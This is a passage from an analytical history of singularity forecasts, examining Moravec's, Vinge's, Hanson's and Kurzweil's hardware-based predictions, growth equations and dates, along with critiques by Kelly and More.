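Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He admitted that the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. He checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible, so the comparison does little to support the estimate.

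*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how Moravec's own dates moved considerably. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by wiring together a million Intel chips. His early essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* also held that electronics could close the gap in a decade. By the end of the 1970s no such project was in sight, and he thought that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories would take about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he gave up on a dedicated supercomputer as well. For *Mind Children* (1988) he made a more careful estimate by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. The result was 10 trillion operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030.

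Ten years later he switched from neuron count to volume, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion operations per second (the 100 million MIPS above), and he lowered the price of the machine to $1,000. The target was now a hundred times harder, but the date hardly changed because data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster than before. The two revisions happened to offset each other, so the stability of the date between the two books does not make it more credible. The larger shifts in the date, from the 1980s to the 1990s and then to the 2020s, came from changes in his view of who would pay for the machine. On the same hardware curve, an Apollo project, a weapons laboratory and a household would reach the threshold at different times.

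### Did hardware hold AI back?

Even an accurate hardware forecast predicts when machine intelligence will arrive only if computing power is what researchers lack. When Moravec began, most AI researchers thought it was not. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec used the history of AI to argue that its progress depended on hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 the computing power that money could buy grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more groups shared them. After 1990 it doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Chess also supported his case, because chess programs kept improving between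 1960 and 1990, when computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines.

The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections to Moravec's argument. First, if progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Second, Moravec had picked his examples from fields such as vision, speech and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need a lot of computing power. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were held back by a lack of encoded knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to solve them.

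Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs as much as their salary, and power per dollar doubles yearly. Each computer reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the rest of the money on their computers, those computers reach that power in year 14. Moravec did not think the ten would succeed, because they could not do enough trial and error and discoveries depend partly on luck. Hanson pointed out that this made the model incomplete, because it left out how many trials the job would take and what each would cost.

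I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine had faced the same difficulty, because the machine's arrival depended on how hard it was to design. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he maintained that in the conditions of the 1990s computing power determined how fast AI advanced. His record of the freeze supports that modest claim fairly well. It also shows that AI can miss thirty years of hardware progress when nobody buys the new hardware for it.

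### Vinge's date and the argument from competition

In 1993 Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend in large part on better hardware, which is why he based his forecast that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030 "largely" on the hardware trend. A later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits "largely" and reads "Based on this trend".

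Vinge took the steady curve of hardware progress from Moravec. He also reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range is almost the same, so his forecast and Moravec's count as one piece of evidence.

The range also leaves little time for software. Vinge expected programming a mind to involve many false starts, and he thought self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. If the hardware might not match the brain until 2032, a deadline of 2030 is too early. The earliest date, 2005, allows only three years for the false starts. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for the previous thirty, and Vinge gave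 calendar years so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline.

Vinge's claim that the singularity is inevitable if it is possible rests on competition, since a country that bans an advance hands it to a rival. The argument works if the advantage is large and visible at each step, and if at least one capable rival will not hold back. It is weaker when the benefit is distant. On Moravec's account, American funders supported AI after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik because they feared another surprise. He says they cut it back around 1970, when the field looked unpromising and the end of the Vietnam War reduced military research. The Cold War continued, but competition pushes people towards what they expect to be useful, and for much of the funding freeze the funders did not expect AI to be useful.

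In Vinge's failure case, hardware levels off because engineers cannot automate chip design. This could happen if brains are far more powerful than most people think. If hardware kept improving at a steady rate, even a ten-billion-fold gap between computers and brains would only postpone the date. But machines might not become clever enough to take over the design work before it becomes too hard for human engineers. He expected people to see the resulting era of very powerful but unintelligent hardware as a golden age, and also as the end of progress.

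By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. In his replies to critics, he offered a half-serious rule called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Since hardware power grows exponentially, each doubling would add only the same amount of usefulness. He did not claim that the rule was true, but he proposed a sign to watch for. If programmers went on building large systems by conventional engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint, but if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely. When he ranked the possible outcomes that September, he put a very fast takeoff first, followed by no singularity because people fail to manage complexity.

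### The Extropians and spontaneous order

The Extropians, a largely libertarian group around Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, discussed these forecasts more keenly than other transhumanists in the 1990s. They expected unlimited progress but did not base this expectation on trends in computer hardware. More's *Extropian Principles* listed "Boundless Expansion" among the movement's aims until the 1998 edition replaced it with "Perpetual Progress", a commitment to keep overcoming limits on human life and intelligence rather than a prediction that members would succeed.

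Their optimism was based on an account of how progress comes about. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, borrowed the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between orders that someone designs, such as a car or a computer program, and spontaneous orders that arise when many separate agents follow general rules. Languages, living species and markets are spontaneous orders. A market has no goal of its own, but what people do in it may stimulate technical advance.

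More's case for markets is about information. A planner directing an economy would need to know what billions of people want and can do. Much of that knowledge is tacit, like a craftsman's feel for the work, and cannot be written down. Official statistics arrive late and need correction. Prices avoid these problems because each person can respond to them without understanding the whole economy. More concluded that governments would direct the improvement of human beings as badly as they had directed industry. He wanted to abolish the American drug regulator and leave people free to experiment on themselves. He thought that people trying many different paths would find things a plan would miss.

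This kind of progress is not guaranteed, because it depends on spontaneous orders, which More called the linchpin of boundless expansion. He held that they require secure property and limits on coercion, and that a market can absorb some interference but breaks down if there is too much or if it affects something vital such as the money supply. His theory also doesn't predict how fast progress will happen. He hoped to get forecasts from a market too, through Hanson's proposal that people bet on scientific and technical questions, such as when a cheap way into space would arrive, so that the odds would combine what everyone knew.

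The information argument is strong against a central planner who tries to run everything, but it does not show that markets alone produce rapid innovation. The computer industry fits that claim poorly. The American military and space programmes bought most of the integrated circuits made before 1965, when few private customers could afford them, and so helped pay for the early part of Moore's curve. Much of the money for AI research came from similar government programmes. More's definition allows for this, since he said that most real orders are mixed, but his policy advice leaves little room for such a mix.

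### The 1998 debate on Vinge

To get the forecasts examined properly, Hanson invited 34 people in 1998 to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list.

One of the commentators, Alexander Chislenko, suggested that people always pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak, because its growth looks most exciting then. World population was such a quantity in 1960. Vinge agreed that this happens but thought computing was different, because computing power is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. That is a fair reason to watch hardware, but it doesn't show that hardware will keep growing.

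Hanson (1998) thought the central issue was timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote in *Singularity*, would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds and an unimaginable world if they had a billion years to do it. Vinge made the same claim about the next few decades, and said the transformation itself would take only a few years. Vinge argued by analogy. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, and humans adapt faster because they can try things out in their heads, so machines that run such simulations even faster should speed progress up again.

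Hanson took this to mean that faster processors mean faster progress, and he gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster over the twentieth century without much increase in economic growth. The programmer Hal Finney replied, in a thread collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their existing pace, the economy would double perhaps every two years, about ten times faster than usual. He was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

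Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more explicit argument, in which faster computers speed up Moore's Law itself. In his scenario, computers match human researchers in about 2035 and take two years to double their own speed. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, after which computing power is infinite. This curve is hyperbolic, and it reaches infinity at a finite date because the argument assumes that a researcher who thinks twice as fast does the next doubling in half the time.

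Hanson doubted that doubling times respond to effort in this way. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a proportional fall in the doubling time. But on Moravec's figures the doubling time had fallen roughly in proportion, from about four years to one, so this comparison is weaker than Hanson thought. His better examples were that putting thousands of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved very little, and that nobody expects doubling the number of chip researchers next year to halve the doubling time. He asked whether anyone had figures on how research staff had grown.

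Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of computers to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not have designed the chips of the time without them. Any resulting speedup was already included in the measured growth, which had been roughly exponential. Sullivan saw no reason for growth to become explosive when computers took over the remaining work. However, the loop of the 1990s still included people, who did not get faster, so the record cannot show what would happen without them.

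Yudkowsky replied that he meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and did not think it described a plausible future. He expected the real process to be faster, since better minds would improve the quality of thought as well as its speed. Hanson's objection also applies to that version, which still assumes that problems do not get harder as quickly as the machines improve.

Hanson based his own forecast on economics. In Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which people's reluctance to wait for returns limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly another 150 years. A new technology could bring the switch forward only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

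Vinge eventually claimed only that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Hanson then gave up. As far as he could tell, the singularity now meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive or how fast the changes would follow.

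## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999–2005

Vinge would not defend a pace for the changes he expected, but Ray Kurzweil was ready to calculate one. Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for the blind and sold speech recognition software. He thought most inventors failed because they finished a product when the market was not ready for it, so he began studying trends to learn what technology would be like several years ahead. He set out the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present, as their ancestors did.

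### Tools that make better tools

The fullest point-by-point statement of the law is in an essay that Kurzweil (2020) reissued for the second book's fifteenth anniversary. Its examples show how one stage supplies tools for the next. DNA gave living things a record of designs that worked, which later experiments could build on. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers designed new ones on computers that worked out many of the details. Kurzweil links the two cases by noting that biological evolution produced the species that makes tools.

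Kurzweil defines "order" as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a data file does not add order, but replacing several complicated theories with a simple one does. He concludes that order grows exponentially and that the "returns" of the process, such as speed and power per dollar, grow exponentially with it. He gives no unit for order, so nobody can check that part of the claim, but returns are easier to check, at least for computers.

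This kind of feedback explains why progress might speed up but does not determine the shape of the curve. Kurzweil expects an exponential because innovators try to improve things by multiples. A chip maker wants the next chip to be twice as good, rather than better by a fixed number of transistors. Moravec had said much the same about postwar computer companies. Both describe what companies aim for, which they may not achieve.

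*The Singularity Is Near* extends the law to all of cosmic history, which it divides into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and one in which "the universe wakes up". The last two are forecasts. As evidence, Kurzweil cites the shrinking time between major steps, from billions of years for the first cells to hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens* and a few years for the spread of the web. He also charts key events in history, which raises Sandberg's concern about how people choose such lists.

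Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every ten years. He concluded that the twentieth century had seen about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first would see about 20,000. Both numbers follow from the doubling time alone, with no other measurement of progress. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, then counting back from its last decade, the twentieth century adds up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20 years. The twenty-first adds up to 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, or 20,460 years, about half of it in the 2090s. Kurzweil does not say what a year of progress consists of.

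### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves exponentially forever. He called each method of solving a problem a paradigm and held that it follows an S-curve, levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. As a paradigm matures, people fund research into a replacement and growth continues on a new S-curve, so the long-run exponential is made up of successive S-curves.

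Kurzweil's main example is computing. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) called Moore's Law the fifth paradigm to bring exponential growth to computers. The four before integrated circuits were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. By then transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit in about twelve years, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional chips to take over as the sixth paradigm.

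He also used the two features of Moore's Law to explain why computing power doubled every year while the number of components doubled only every two. Over two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled and each ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled, which is the same as doubling every year.

The account of how one paradigm replaces another is good history, and it gives forecasters something useful to look for, since each successor was already working in some niche before the older method reached its limits. But a series of S-curves need not produce exponential growth. Suppose each new technology has a performance ceiling a hundred times higher than the last. If a new one arrives every 13 years, performance doubles every two years on average. If one arrives every 27 years, it doubles only every four, and if the gaps between arrivals keep lengthening, the growth rate keeps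 falling. The overall pace depends on when successors arrive and how much better they are. Kurzweil inferred both from the record of computing, which contained four replacements by 2005.

### The equations of 2002

Kurzweil wanted a reason for the pace as well as a record of it, so he built a small model, which he showed to Moravec and later explained to Max More. It has three variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. As More and Kurzweil print it, the model starts from two equations:

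V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt

According to the first, computing power is proportional to knowledge. According to the second, knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing that people do. Differentiating the second gives dW/dt = C₂V, and putting in the first gives

dW/dt = C₁C₂W.

Knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), and computing power, V, grows with it. The 2002 version omits W₀, the knowledge available at the start, because its integral runs from time zero. Taken literally, that model begins with no knowledge and therefore no computing power, and both stay at zero. Kurzweil corrected this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his second book.

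An ordinary exponential was too slow for Kurzweil's data, in which the doubling time had fallen from three years to one over the century. He therefore added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, as N = N₀e^(bt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times power per dollar:

dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂N₀e^(bt) W.

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate, C₁C₂N₀e^(bt), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate over time gives the logarithm of W, so

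W = A exp(a·e^(bt)), where a = C₁C₂N₀/b and A is a constant.

This is a double exponential. In the 2002 exchange, Kurzweil gave a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and also called it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so his expression reduces to the form C^(t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the equation requires the rate to rise by the same percentage. The 2005 appendix has the correct form.

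The error had little effect on his dates, which came from a separate formula fitted to data. A C^(t²) curve can match that formula's values in 1900 and 2000 and its growth rate in 2000. That curve reaches Kurzweil's most distant hardware threshold, the computing power of the whole human race for $1,000, in about 2054, compared with 2049 for the correct form.

A more serious problem is that Kurzweil assumed the growth of N, spending on computing, instead of deriving it. If spending levelled off, the model would reduce to an ordinary exponential, and if spending halved, the growth rate would halve too. Because the pace depends on how much people choose to spend on computers, the model describes a trend rather than a law.

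The model also implies far too little growth in spending. It makes the growth rate proportional to spending, N, so if the growth rate tripled over the century, spending must have tripled too. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2002, so the model requires more than $300 billion a year in 1900, when the machines were mechanical calculators. Real spending must have multiplied many thousands of times while the growth rate only tripled. This suggests that each further increase takes much more effort than the one before, which the equations do not account for.

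Hal Finney made this objection in general terms to similar equations by Moravec, in a comment that appears in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 message to the Extropians' email list. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would become harder. The person who replied to him complained more broadly that such exercises try to redo fifty years of economists' work on growth.

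The early part of the record also lacks the feedback that the model describes. In 1910 people made little use of calculators to design better ones, yet price-performance was already growing. Until computers began to help design computers, something else must have driven the growth, presumably human engineers and the people who paid them.

### Surge or wall

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, thought Kurzweil's first equation, V = C₁W, too pessimistic because it makes each new piece of knowledge add a fixed amount of computing power. He pointed out that the gains from independent inventions multiply. If a better sorting method halves the work, a new computer design gets twice the computing from the same circuits, and a new kind of circuit fits twice as many into the same space, the combined gain is eightfold. On this view V = exp(W), leaving out the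 constants.

He then considered who produces the knowledge. If a fixed number of people work unaided at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's Law. If computers produce all of it, then dW/dt = V = exp(W). The solution is V = −1/t, which is infinite at t = 0. He considered a mixture most realistic, in which people keep working steadily and computers gradually overtake them:

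dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

Moravec's curve also goes to infinity at t = 0, but for most of its history it is almost indistinguishable from the ordinary Moore's Law curve. If human work alone would double computing power every two years, Moravec's curve is 0.1 per cent above that trend twenty years before the singularity, 3 per cent above it ten years before, and a third above it four years before. It reaches twice the trend only two years before. If the model were right, a forecaster who watched only price-performance would have very little warning.

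Moravec soon judged V = exp(W) too optimistic, because some new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete and because searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He weakened the assumption to see when the infinity would disappear. It remained even when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or fourth root. It also remained in a much more modest case, where the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, so that total power is V = W². With the human contribution included, the solution is W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Growth became exponential only when he reduced the assumption to V = W.

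There is a general test for all these cases. If W grows at the speed V(W), then gaining a small amount dW takes a time dW/V(W). The time needed to go from the present level to infinity is the sum of all these small times,

T = ∫ dW/V(W), taken from the present W to infinity.

If the integral is finite, W reaches infinity at a time T from now, the outcome called a wall in the 2002 exchange. If the integral is infinite, W grows without limit but is finite at every date, which was called a surge. The table applies the test with W starting at 1 and no separate human contribution. One unit of time is how long W takes to grow 2.7-fold when V = W, the case of plain exponential growth.

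| V(W) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| W | never |
| W(1 + log W) | never |
| W(1 + log W)^1.1 | 10 |
| W^1.01 | 100 |
| W^1.1 | 10 |
| W² | 1 |
| exp(W) | 0.37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the power of a logarithm. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that he could get arbitrarily close to the boundary between them. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm, and then by the logarithm of that, gives faster and faster growth that never reaches infinity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the growth reach infinity.

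A contributor to the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Hanson gathered in 1998 remarked that a simple resistive term removes any singularity, and that real processes always have such a term. This holds if the resistance grows faster than the force driving growth. For example, if dW/dt = W² − W³/1,000, W levels off at 1,000. Resistance proportional to W would not be enough, because W² eventually exceeds it.

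Kurzweil agreed with Moravec that V = exp(W) was too optimistic and V = W too pessimistic, and he told More that the difference between a wall and a surge came down to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He chose the surge, explaining in the 2005 appendix that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and that the data so far matched a double exponential. But finite matter and energy would also stop a double exponential, only somewhat later than a curve that reaches infinity, so they give no reason to prefer either curve for the next fifty years. The doubling times he gave More fit a hyperbola equally well.

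Kurzweil's verbal description of the law favours the wall, a finite date at which knowledge becomes infinite. He says that people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and he calls this another positive feedback loop. Resources (N) would then rise with knowledge (W). If N is proportional to W, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W², as in Moravec's modest case, and becomes infinite at a finite date. The same would happen even if N rose only with the hundredth root of W, because the rate would be proportional to W^1.01. Kurzweil's curve stays finite because his equation sets spending on a fixed schedule instead of letting it rise with knowledge.

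The appendix also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this overstated, because doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to each user, and he preferred n log n. Adding a term of that form gives dW/dt = W + W log W, the second row of the table, whereas Metcalfe's n² would have made W infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's objection to n² is sensible, but his argument shows only that the value to each user grows more slowly than n. If that value grew as the tenth root of n, for example, W would still become infinite in finite time.

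### The fitted formula

For his actual dates Kurzweil used a formula fitted to twentieth-century calculators and computers. It gives the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys in a given year:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The formula is a double exponential because its exponent contains an exponential. In 1900 the term with base 3.4 equals 1, so the formula gives 10^(6 − 11) = 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or one every 28 hours. In 2000 the term equals 3.4, giving 10^(20.4 − 11) = 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling times in the table come from the slope of the formula at each date.

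| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 49 months |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 8 months |

These doubling times are longer than the three years, two years and one year that Kurzweil gives for the start, middle and end of the century. The formula does not reach a one-year doubling time until 2015. Other choices within the scatter of the data would have been as reasonable, and later measurements are a better check than the fit.

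Kurzweil used an estimate of the brain's computing power as his threshold. In 2002 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second (cps) per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶ cps, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. With either figure, his formula predicts that a $1,000 computer will match the brain in about 2023. He estimated that simulating the detailed behaviour of every connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps, which the formula predicts for 2031. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ cps gives 2017. As with Moravec's own forecast, a large error in the brain estimate moves the date by only a few years, provided the formula holds.

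The formula assumes that the doubling time of price-performance keeps shrinking, which has little effect on the date for matching one brain but a large effect on later dates. If the doubling time stayed at the formula's value for 2000, a $1,000 computer would match a brain in 2026 instead of 2023. It would match all of humanity, which Kurzweil counted in 2005 as ten billion brains or 10²⁶ cps, in 2066 instead of 2049.

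### How Kurzweil reached 2029

The formula covers hardware only. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell it from a person. He made a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which the Long Now Foundation administers. The date is older than the published equations, and in a talk transcribed on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls using price-performance data in 1999 to make the prediction. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, had given a range of 2020 to 2050.

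Kurzweil allowed six years, from 2023 to 2029, for developing the software. He wrote in 2005 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, working out its principles of operation and copying them. He told More that they had already modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He also argued that the task was of manageable size. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he put its compressed size at 23 million. He attributed the brain's much greater complexity to learning and to a partly random growth process specified by the genome.

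The genome argument limits how long the brain's design can be, but a short design may still be hard to understand, and a large part of the problem is how cells read it. The count of regions is more relevant. If 24 of 300 regions were finished in 2002, the rest would require fewer than four doublings, so one doubling every seven years would have been enough to finish by 2029. That is a modest rate, but the calculation assumes that understanding grows exponentially and that the remaining regions are no harder than the first ones. Kurzweil gave no series of region counts over time.

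AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the book's argument with page references and lists the evidence he did offer. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and researchers turned new data into working models quickly. The first two measure tools and data, and only the third concerns understanding. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never put the speed of software progress in years or compared it with hardware, so his argument does not establish that the software would be ready on time.

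In his exchange with More, Kurzweil gave one figure, estimating that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years. That implies a gain of about 23-fold between 2002 and 2029, while the hardware formula gives 150 million-fold. His best example of progress in software was speech recognition. In 1985 a $5,000 program recognised 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2002 a $50 program recognised 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. But the later program also ran on a much faster computer, so the comparison does not separate better software from better hardware.

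### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Kurzweil distinguished the singularity from a machine passing the Turing test. In his 2002 exchange with More, he put the singularity at around 2045 to give biotechnology, nanotechnology, computing and other trends time to mature together. *The Singularity Is Near* gave the date a numerical basis, which AI Impacts reconstructs as follows.

In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ cps. People will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines will supply

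10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps,

which equals the whole human race. Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, and each year's new machines would supply 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains. That would be the singularity.

The formula in the same book's appendix gives different dates. It reaches 10¹⁷ cps in 2026, earlier than the main text, but does not reach 10²⁶ until 2049. In 2045 it gives 10^24.4, so a trillion dollars would buy about 24 million times human brainpower rather than a billion times. Reaching a billion times would take about $40 trillion a year. Price-performance would have to double about every six months to rise from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in 2045, as the main text requires, and the formula never gives a rate that fast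 in that period.

The choice of a billion is harder to defend than the arithmetic. The table uses the formula and holds spending constant at a trillion dollars a year.

| New machines each year, as a multiple of all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 |
| 1,000 | 2034 |
| 1 million | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 2049 |

AI Impacts notes that the law does not determine which row is the singularity, and that it is unclear why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. It also objects that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of human brains. This matters little, because when price-performance more than doubles every year, all the older machines combined have less computing power than those produced in the newest year.

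Kurzweil has kept the date 2045 but changed what he predicts for it. In 2002 he associated it with the maturing of several trends, and in 2005 with machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time. According to the publisher's description of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

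In answers to questions about the 2005 book, Kurzweil also explained that machine intelligence would have access to its own design and would improve it in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people could not follow. This mechanism resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil's calculation does not include it. He got the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 by extending the old curve through a period in which, by his own account, its causes change.

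### Kelly's objection

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against giving the singularity a date in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium. An exponential drawn on an ordinary graph looks flat for a long time and then shoots up near the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. Philip Winston illustrated this by extending such a graph ten years at a time. Each time, the part that had looked vertical became flat and a new vertical part appeared at the edge. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line and no point stands out. Kelly concluded that someone plotting progress in 1800, or at any other date, would also have found the singularity near.

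An exponential curve has no special point. Moving s years forward along the curve e^(gt) gives e^(gs) × e^(gt), the same curve multiplied by a constant, so the "knee of the curve" moves with the scale of the graph. Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, whose growth rate changes over time, but that rate is itself an ordinary exponential and so has no special point either. The objection that the knee is arbitrary would fail for a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date, but Kurzweil had rejected hyperbolic growth.

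In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he had never meant a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but it is difficult to see past the horizon from outside. This is consistent with his equations and answers the part of Kelly's essay that treats the singularity as a mathematical infinity. But it doesn't establish a date for the singularity or answer Kelly's complaint that the curve has no special point, finite or infinite.

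Kurzweil could have answered Kelly better with an argument from his own Edge talk, that biological intelligence is fixed at around 10²⁶ cps while machine intelligence keeps growing. A rising curve crosses a fixed level on the same date however the graph is drawn, and he put that crossing at about 2030. Kelly's objection would have had little force if Kurzweil had called this crossing the singularity. Instead he chose a later date and a multiple of a billion, and the objection applies to that choice.

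The event horizon is also an awkward metaphor for his view. A black hole's horizon has a definite position, which depends on its mass, and unlike More's moving horizon, which Kurzweil had accepted, it does not retreat as a traveller approaches. The metaphor does suit Kelly in one respect. A traveller falling into a very large black hole notices nothing unusual when crossing the horizon, and Kelly thought people would likewise recognise the great transition only after passing through it, as the first speakers must have done with language.

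Kelly also questioned whether human minds could start the redesign cycle. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot make a mind more intelligent than its own. People might have the same limit, or they might be able to build a mind equal to their own but not a superior one. Kelly regarded the human ability to start the cycle as an assumption, and neither the price-performance curve nor the equations provide evidence for or against it.

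## The dispute among transhumanists over inevitability, 2002–2021

Kevin Kelly asked whether human minds could start the redesign cycle. Max More thought they probably could, but that nothing guaranteed it. In the 2002 exchange that also contains the growth equations, More called Kurzweil's trend analysis the most persuasive anyone had produced, but he did not accept its conclusion. He pointed out that eighteenth-century writers had also believed progress was inevitable, and said that history since then had made him wary of all such arguments, at least those tied to a specific time.

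### What could slow the curve

More's first doubt concerns the gap between inventing a technology and using it. Kurzweil's curve might describe how fast engineers develop new technology, but steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to have widespread effects. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, when companies had reorganised around them. More, who advised companies on change, reported that projects to install customer-management software often failed. The software usually worked, but managers had left the old procedures and staff incentives in place.

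He concluded that some parts of technology and society advance faster than others, and that the slower ones hold back the faster. Kurzweil agreed that the rates differ but denied that this slows anything important. He said that people who still plough with oxen do not slow Intel's chip design. He added that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that organisations unable to adapt would lose out to others.

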